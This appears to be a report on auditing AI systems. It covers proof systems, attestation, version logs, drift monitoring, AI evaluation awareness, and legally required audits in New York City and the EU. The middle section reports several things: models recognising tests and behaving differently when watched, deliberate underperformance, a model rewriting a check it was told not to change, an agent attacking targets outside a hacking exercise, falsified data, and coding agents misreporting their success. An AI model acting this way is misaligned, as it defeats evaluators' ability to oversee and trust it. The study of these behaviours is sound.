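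Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 proof system that needed 41 minutes per answer for MobileNet, an image-recognition model far smaller than a large language model. Researchers have since built proof systems for language models, but Cai and colleagues still described the extra computation as substantial in 2025. In 2026, Godinot and colleagues warned that such methods can be expensive and usually need the company's active cooperation.

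An auditor could reduce the computing time by asking for proofs of only some answers. The company would first commit to a record of everything it had sent its customers, so that it could not replace a false answer after learning which ones the auditor would check. If 5% of the answers came from another model, asking for proofs of 60 randomly chosen answers would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one. At the 2022 speed, 60 proofs would take 41 hours. Customers would also have to confirm that the recorded answers were the ones they received.

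Even a valid proof doesn't show that the answer is correct or the model fair, because it is as easy to produce one for a biased model as for a fair one. Godinot and colleagues list some methods that prove more, including one that certifies fairness on the data a system receives in use.

Secure hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that the owner of the computer cannot read or alter from outside. When the model and its software load, the chip calculates their hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the one from the audit, a process called attestation.

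Cai and colleagues measured the cost for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (weights) on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Measure | Normal | Secure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

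The last row matters most to a provider that charges by the token and serves many customers at once. A 3% loss is small, but the largest models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and a test on one chip cannot measure the loss from protecting that traffic.

Attestation shows what software one machine has loaded. To be sure that a given answer came from that machine, customers need a secure connection that ends inside the protected part of the chip. The check doesn't cover anything outside that part, such as a filter that rewrites answers. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to inspect the software behind the hash, since a chip will sign even a program designed to deceive. Most importantly, the provider has to offer attestation.

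### Keeping a finding up to date

Companies also change their systems after an audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption fails.

The hiring audit described earlier found that version 4.2 of the tool, with a cut-off of 70, invited men and women at nearly equal rates between January and June 2026. That finding still holds for those months, but an employer who relies on it for July's applicants is assuming that several things have stayed the same.

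| Assumption | How to check it | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The employer still uses version 4.2 | Compare the file's hash with the audited one every day | Suspend the finding and test the new version |
| The cut-off is still 70 | Read the log of settings | Recalculate the gap from the recorded scores |
| The applicants are similar | Compare their experience and previous jobs every month | Draw a new sample of applicants |
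| Recruiters treat the recommendations as before | Count their overrides every month | Measure the gap in the final decisions |

A company needs to keep a version log to make these checks possible. For every change, including temporary changes and experiments on small groups of users, the log should give the time, the hash of the new model or settings, the share of users affected and the reason. The hash is needed because a model can change and keep its product name, as one did in Facchini's audit. Facebook kept this kind of record in 2020. Jackson reports that the company gave the congressional committee a full list of the break-glass measures and their dates, but the public has descriptions of only 12.

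A company could leave a change out of its log, so an auditor should also monitor the system from outside. A hiring tool normally gives the same application the same score every time, so the auditor can resubmit 500 stored applications each night and check whether any scores differ. This has a 99% chance of catching a change that affects 1% of applications, but only a 39% chance of catching one that affects 0.1%.

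A chatbot's answers vary, so the auditor has to use a statistical test such as the one in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor can compare new answers with a set collected from the same service during the audit, so they don't need the model's weights. Comparing each day's answers with the previous day's would be a mistake, because a series of small changes could each escape notice. The auditor could make the checks harder to recognise by storing answers to 2,000 prompts and using 25 of them a day, so that no prompt repeats for 80 days.

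At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, a daily test would cost less than $365 a year. But if its false-alarm rate were 1%, it would raise three or four false alarms a year. If the auditor runs a second test on fresh prompts after every alarm, and reports a change only when both tests find a difference, a false report will occur by chance about once in 27 years. If each test detects a particular change 80% of the time, both will detect it on 64% of days, and the auditor will still have a 95% chance of catching it within three days.

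Some changes should prompt a review without waiting for a statistical alarm. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing after a new release or a serious incident, monitoring settings and behaviour automatically, and examining things that change more slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. The auditor and the company should agree in advance which changes count as major, because otherwise the company will be tempted to describe each update as minor.

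Strict rules could also discourage useful changes. If every update suspended an audit finding, a company might put off fixing a security flaw or making a change like Facebook's to limit false election claims. An audit contract could let the company make emergency changes immediately if it logs them and the auditor retests the system within, say, two weeks. Until the retest, the auditor's public register should list the finding as under review, so that customers know it describes the earlier version.

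## Testing AI models that can recognise a test

An auditor may test the version that customers use, without interference from the company, and still get misleading results because the model behaves differently in a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but a language model can often recognise a test without instruction from its developer, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2024, during a text-retrieval test, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted a sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

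A model's ability to recognise a test can distort the results in either direction. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, while one that breaks rules because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real may look more dangerous than it is. Researchers have also found that some models can deliberately underperform on tests of ability, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

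### Four ways to measure awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the AUC scale used for the sepsis model, where guessing gives 0.5.

Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But the model may answer dishonestly, and the question itself may make it suspicious. The score also depends on the materials. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. About 11% of the variation in the answers came from which model had written the replies in the real conversations, and this could change how the models ranked.

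Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can also search that text for remarks about being in a test. This gives a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, since it may do so without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledges that the models' awareness of being tested does not always appear in their reasoning. The method may become less useful if models gain more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more of this control than the previous model had.

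In a third method, a judge, usually another AI model, compares a test transcript with a real one and tries to pick the real one. If it picks the test half the time, it cannot tell them apart. The auditor needs real transcripts of similar situations, because otherwise the judge may simply choose the less dramatic transcript.

With white-box access, researchers can look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple program could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7. This shows that the activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects the model's behaviour. Researchers can test for an effect by suppressing the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*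 (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing activity linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Awareness had probably improved the model's test results, although the suppression may also have impaired its judgement in other ways.

### The first measurements

Researchers began systematically measuring models' awareness of being tested in 2025. Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to pick out tests, and the best scored 0.83. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found mentions of evaluations in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in up to a third of runs in some tests.

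When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in autumn 2025, Apollo could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called this awareness an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic.

More models can now recognise tests. Li and colleagues compared model families from three companies, and in each family the newest model was the best at spotting tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them.

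### Making an audit look real

Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, uses one AI model to audit another. The auditing model plays the user and invents the surroundings, including the results of the tested model's actions. Invented material often reveals that the situation is a test, for example because the code is too tidy.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditing model a library of real material to copy or adapt: system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), tool definitions (descriptions of the software the model can operate) and codebases (the files of a software project). They ran 50 audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with each version of the auditor. In each audit, Claude had to make faulty code pass a check that no fix could satisfy. The user had told Claude not to change the check,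 so rewriting it was cheating.

A judge then compared each audit transcript with 25 real coding sessions. It picked the audit as the real one 4.6% of the time with the standard auditor and 32.8% of the time with the library. The library removed some of the clues, but the judge still picked the real session about two times in three.

The 32.8% comes from a judge comparing transcripts, so it does not measure how often the tested model believed that the task was real. The judge had both an audit transcript and a real one, and knew that one of them was a test, while the tested model had only its own situation to go on. The real sessions all came from one researcher's work, and judges differed greatly in how well they spotted audits.

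The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Awareness of being tested may have had little effect on this kind of cheating, or the audits may not have been realistic enough to reveal one. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test. The judge was right two times in three, which suggests that plenty of clues remained.

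Some situations look like tests even in realistic surroundings. In one scenario, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with the library, the judge almost never picked this audit over a real transcript. Rewriting the scenario raised that rate to 15.0%, and adding the library as well raised it to 19.3%. Real conversations with harmful requests also tended to look like tests to Sonnet 4.5. Auditors may therefore be unable to make a test of extreme behaviour convincing, because a real emergency would look like a test too.

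### Replaying real conversations

A company can also build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message and had the model under test write the next reply. Other models then checked the replies for misbehaviour. The table shows three signs of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested.

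| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replayed conversations | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning says that this is a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning discusses grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

So the replays were much harder to recognise than ordinary tests. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model would be continuing another model's conversations, and might detect the unfamiliar style.

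Replays can also forecast how a new model will behave. The researchers looked at types of prohibited content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But they underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This fault was 21 times more common in real use than the replays had predicted, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service.

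This method intrudes on users' privacy, since every test reuses something a person wrote, perhaps about their health or marriage. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and reported only totals. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

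Outside auditors seldom have such records, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to publication. Estimates from these conversations of how often a model misbehaved were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model meets a strict limit.

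Both kinds of replay will usually miss very rare failures, as random black-box queries do. A replay of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The company could include a larger share of risky conversations and correct the estimate afterwards, but old conversations may never involve a new model's new abilities. Auditors therefore still need purpose-built tests for the worst failures, even though models recognise those tests most easily.

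### Results from the second half of 2026

Developers and outside evaluators have measured evaluation awareness in several of the newest models. The OpenAI and Apollo figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's system card, published in September. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Model and setting | What the evaluators counted | Rate | Earlier model |
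|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed coding tasks | Reasoning shows awareness | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | Reasoning shows awareness | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, automated audits | Internal activity links awareness to a choice | 43% | 35% (Mythos 5.1) |

These rates are not comparable because the tests and measures differ. Apollo's figure for Astra rose to 50.6% when the model had the most time to reason.

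The first row comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given its coding agent. Another model simulated the results of Astra's actions, so that Astra could not damage live systems. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the two apart. However, Astra may notice clues that Sol misses.

In these replays, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

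The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. This happened in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. But the institute notes that in real security incidents, other companies' models took such actions after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

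### How far awareness undermines audit findings

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argued in late 2025 that traditional safety tests had become much less informative. Apollo, which had only three days to test Astra, likewise concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

The meaning of one of Apollo's results depends on how often the model recognised the test without showing it. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra never falsifies data when it recognises a test, and it recognised half of the runs as tests, then it falsified data in 0.34% of the others, which is still far below Sol's rate. Under the same assumption, it would have to have recognised about 99.5% of the runs to reach Sol's 36% in the others. That is well above the stated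 rate, but the stated rate is only a lower limit.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models they examined behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the true purpose of the test improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

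Telling a model that it is being tested adds no information if the model has already recognised the test, so the lack of an effect does not prove that awareness is harmless. Newer models may also react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at the test's purpose, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose matters most.

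Anthropic still uses its alignment tests as evidence of safety, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". cheema complains that Anthropic gives the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 without saying whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, readers cannot tell how much to adjust the audit's other results.

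The evidence does not justify discarding these audits or taking low rates of misbehaviour at face value. An auditor should measure how awareness of being tested affects each model on each type of task, by running the same scenarios with and without clues that they are tests. A large difference means the results depend on awareness, but a small one is reassuring only if the model had not already recognised the version without clues as a test. The auditor can check this by comparing that version with real use.

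After release, auditors can also examine what models did in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by reporting that it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one of them. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the rate may differ elsewhere. Such a study can also find a fault only after users have encountered it.

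## Judging legally required audits: hiring tools in New York City and large platforms in the EU

In most of the audits described so far, the company agreed to the audit or outsiders worked without its help. New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools, and EU law requires them of the largest online platforms and search engines. In both places, the audited company or its software vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The laws differ in who sets the criteria, what the auditor may see, whether anyone must test the deployed system, what the public learns, and what happens after a bad result.

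### A formula without a pass mark

Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Since July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to use an automated tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Nobody who helped develop, sell or use the tool may audit it.

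The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, chose the impact ratio as the measure. If the tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the auditor divides 0.30 by 0.50 and gets a ratio of 0.6 for women. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, which can reveal a disparity that doesn't appear when sex and race or ethnicity are measured separately. The calculation does not cover age or disability.

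Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool gets 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. But employers have a reason to avoid publishing such a result, because it falls below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule and would be awkward in a discrimination lawsuit.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample, although few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.48/0.52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.06/0.14, or 0.43. The published audit would correctly report 0.92, but readers would learn little from it about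 who gets an interview.

Small employers may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, so the rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Suppose the tool selects 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women at one employer, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6. At the other employers in the pool, it selects 40% of both the 4,500 men and the 4,500 women. Across the whole pool, it selects 41% of men and 39% of women, and the ratio rises to 0.95. Different cut-offs or job requirements could easily cause such a difference between employers. The pooled ratio is useful evidence about the tool in general, but people applying to the first employer would also want to see that employer's own ratio.

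Auditors who lack enough real records may use test data if they explain why. The law gives them no right to inspect the model, the employer's settings or what recruiters do with the recommendations, so an employer can comply without anyone examining the deployed system as a whole.

### Employers that decide the law does not apply

Employers have a good deal of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors can skip the audit, and outsiders cannot easily see how much weight recruiters give it.

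In the law's first months, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Employers that posted nothing may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not cover their tools, so a missing document is not proof of a violation. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups that evenly, but an employer with a worse result could also have dropped the tool, or decided that the law did not cover it, and published nothing.

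*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, three quarters of their test calls went to the wrong place. The department had also checked 32 companies and identified one violation, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Even a good hotline would miss most cases because applicants rarely learn that software rejected them, especially when the employer has failed to send the notice.

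The department has since become more active. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, brought a focus on enforcement from the US Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicted after his first ten months that enforcement would become more aggressive and sophisticated, with more money and staff. The city is also developing a broader strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

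More inspectors could catch employers that admit to using a covered tool but have no audit. The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so a full year could cost almost $550,000. Inspectors would have more trouble with an employer that claims its recruiters give the score little weight. To limit this defense, the department could widen its definition of a covered tool, or the city could require every employer that uses scoring software to explain publicly why the law does not apply.

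### What an EU auditor may demand

The yearly audit under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act covers all the duties that the relevant chapter places on very large platforms and search engines, from handling complaints to reducing systemic risks. It also covers any voluntary codes they have signed. An audit firm must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*).

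Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform must give the auditor all the data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and access to its staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. Relevant subcontractors have the same duty. An auditor with these rights could use the white-box and outside-the-box methods that auditors of AI models usually have to negotiate for. The rules also count an error or omission in a test environment as a misstatement, just like a false figure in a document, so the auditor has to consider whether the system they are shown matches the one in use.

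For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative one makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

The auditor writes the audit criteria, but bases them on the benchmarks that the platform uses to check its own compliance. Under the European Commission's rules, a platform that meets its own benchmark still passes if the auditor thinks the benchmark needs improving, with a conclusion of "positive with comments".

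For every duty, the auditor must test the platform's internal controls and analyse evidence of compliance, including evidence about algorithmic systems. The auditor has to test an algorithmic system itself only when there are reasonable doubts about compliance or when the auditor considers a test necessary. The preamble goes further and describes tests in simulated environments and on live systems, including automated collection of public data and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, but it only guides interpretation of the regulation and creates no separate duty.

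When auditors use samples, they choose them without interference from the platform. They must allow for changes to the service during the year and for personalisation, since two users may see very different versions of the same feed.

| Question | New York City, Local Law 144 | EU, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The city sets the measure, but no pass mark | The Act sets broad duties, and the platform supplies benchmarks |
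| What may the auditor see? | Whatever the employer or vendor hands over | All necessary data, systems, staff and premises |
| Must the auditor test the deployed system? | No, past results or test data are enough | Only if there are reasonable doubts or the auditor thinks it necessary |
| What does the public get? | A summary with the impact ratios | The report, minus confidential parts, and the platform's response |
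| What follows a bad result? | Nothing under this law | The platform must respond within a month, and the Commission may use the findings |

A platform may reject an auditor's recommendation if it justifies the decision and explains how it will comply in another way. The public gets the report about three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine, because the Commission must establish a breach itself.

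### The first nineteen reports

The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, an analysis for the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory. The consultancy FTI audited X, and the specialist firm Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. The table gives Zornetta's count of the duties that each of seven services met.

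| Service and auditor | Met | Partly met | Not met | No verdict, Commission investigating | No verdict, other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| YouTube (EY) | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| TikTok (KPMG) | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| AliExpress (KPMG) | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| X (FTI) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |

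These results are a poor basis for ranking the platforms. Facebook has no failures partly because EY gave no verdict on 14 duties, including the main ones on systemic risk. Booking.com did badly partly because its records were too poor for Deloitte to rely on. Wikipedia's perfect score includes a pass for using the Commission's reporting templates, although the rules that created those templates had not yet taken effect.

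### Duties that auditors declined to judge

AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all under investigation by the Commission, received disclaimers of opinion on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks. EY said the investigation of Facebook might produce significant evidence against the company, so the firm did not have enough evidence to form an opinion. This followed a position paper from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, which advised members to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might hold material that the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared professional or legal trouble if they passed a platform that the Commission later found in breach.

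Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, rejects the auditors' argument. Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. The need to protect sensitive information could justify removing passages from the public report, but not skipping the work. The auditors also could not blame the platform, since EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel adds that companies have only very limited rights to refuse to incriminate themselves, and that the auditors had not raised the point.

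The regulation does allow auditors to omit a conclusion if they explain why. But the explanation given here, that someone else might hold contrary evidence, could apply to almost any question, and an auditor's opinion normally rests on the evidence the auditor could gather. EY could have reported what it found and noted that the Commission was still investigating. Holznagel argues that an open investigation should itself count as a reason for doubt, which under the regulation would require more testing. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice of omitting conclusions for this reason.

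The accounting firms also disclaimed any opinion on the algorithmic systems themselves. In its YouTube report, EY gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on their design, operation and monitoring. It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

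The duty to assess systemic risk covers the design of recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what users see, so an auditor can hardly judge compliance with it without forming a view on that design. EY did examine some aspects of YouTube's algorithms as evidence of compliance, and on a charitable reading it was only warning readers not to treat a finding about specific duties as a guarantee of the whole system. Holznagel argues that the algorithms should be tested because they might malfunction. Testing is mandatory only when auditors have reasonable doubts, but he thinks the work of researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had given them plenty, and they were free to test even without doubts.

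### Definitions supplied by the platform

Many of the Act's terms need a precise definition before an auditor can check compliance. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It also had to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. It set the threshold at seven infringements in a year, followed by a 24-hour block on the content in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient and found no case in which EY had rejected one of Meta's definitions.

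Platforms also defined the same words differently. Users must be able to change how a recommender system works through an option that is "directly and easily accessible". *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found that Pinterest took this to mean a pop-up and one click, while Snapchat required only that the tools be available to all users. An option deep in a settings menu might therefore meet Snapchat's definition but not Pinterest's.

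Holznagel argues that the audit criterion must be the Act itself and that auditors must interpret it, even if they reach different answers. Zornetta reports that, before the rules became final, several accounting firms told the Commission that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make reports harder to compare and could compromise the auditors' independence. Their concerns were reasonable, but FTI showed that an auditor could set a measurable criterion even under these rules. To check whether X's terms of service were in plain language, it applied published readability tests and stated the benchmark.

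### How the auditors checked recommender systems

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For YouTube, EY looked at recommendations before and after changing a user's settings and found that the settings made a difference, but did not state how large. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked only that users could find and change the setting. KPMG could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year because it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender systems.

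A version log and regular retesting are meant to deal with the problem KPMG had, a system that keeps changing. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok got less favourable conclusions where KPMG admitted limits, while YouTube passed on the basis of bolder claims. EY reported that YouTube could tell minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the ages users had entered. The comparison covers only the published versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing.

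Chapman notes that Pinterest's auditor read code and documentation to check that opting out of profiling changed the recommendations. FTI had planned to test X's recommender system but did not, for lack of resources. Chapman considers the before-and-after check at YouTube the strongest method and wants other auditors to adopt it. The check also requires little more than some accounts and a record of what appears in their feeds.

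Solarova and colleagues propose going further with automated accounts that imitate users. To test whether a platform illegally profiles minors to target advertisements at them, they would create two sets of accounts that differ only in age, 14 to 17 and 18 to 25. Each account would search for a topic such as gaming and then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the platform did not show the younger accounts significantly fewer advertisements on their chosen topics than the older ones, the researchers would conclude that it was profiling minors.

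That last inference isn't yet justified. A small study may find no significant difference even when a large one exists, so the platform could look guilty only because the auditor used too few accounts. A gaming advertisement may also appear because the user is watching a gaming video, which doesn't require profiling. A fairer test would give the younger accounts different histories, have them all watch the same videos, and check whether the advertisements still matched each account's earlier interests. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that such audits are technically demanding, that automated accounts behave unlike real people, and that results have been hard to replicate. They would add these tests to conventional audits, which can examine staffing, security and procedures that can't be observed through automated accounts.

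### Where outside evidence disagrees

Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users label posts as paid promotion and to show the label clearly to others. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares eight reports from the first round, and all eight platforms passed on this requirement. X had no labelling tool but passed because its users could type a hashtag such as "#ad". Deloitte's sample for LinkedIn was a single video showing how to reach its labelling tool. EY's report on Pinterest described how advertisements are labelled but did not mention the separate label for influencers.

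Research by Annabell's team had found that the tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were hard to find or to see. The auditors and the researchers may have looked at the same button and disagreed only about how visible the law requires it to be, since the Act sets no standard and none of the reports proposed one. But people who try to label a post are better placed to notice that a button is hard to find than a firm that interviews the managers responsible for it. Interviews with managers or other responsible staff were the only procedure common to all eight audits.

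The Act also entitles users to a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but did not save the user's choice, so people had to select it again. According to Holznagel, EY did not mention the problem. An auditor who checks only once that the option exists will miss this fault, because it appears when the user returns.

A platform's own explanations can be wrong too. Solarova and colleagues cite a test of TikTok's explanations to users of why it recommended a video. TikTok attached "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who used these explanations to check other statements about how the system works would be relying on unreliable evidence.

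FTI, the most critical auditor, made a similar mistake in X's favour. It relied on X's internal processes and concluded that the company gave researchers proper access to public data. The Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view and later fined X partly over researcher access. FTI would have learned more from researchers who had applied for access than from X's description of its procedure.

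### X replaces its auditor

In other respects FTI was much tougher than its peers. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, but FTI still judged the duties under investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. It reported basic gaps in how X had assessed the risks from its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, which it treated purely as a safeguard. FTI objected that leaving the posts up could also create risks, and expected X to assess both effects.

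X declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, published in late November 2025, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

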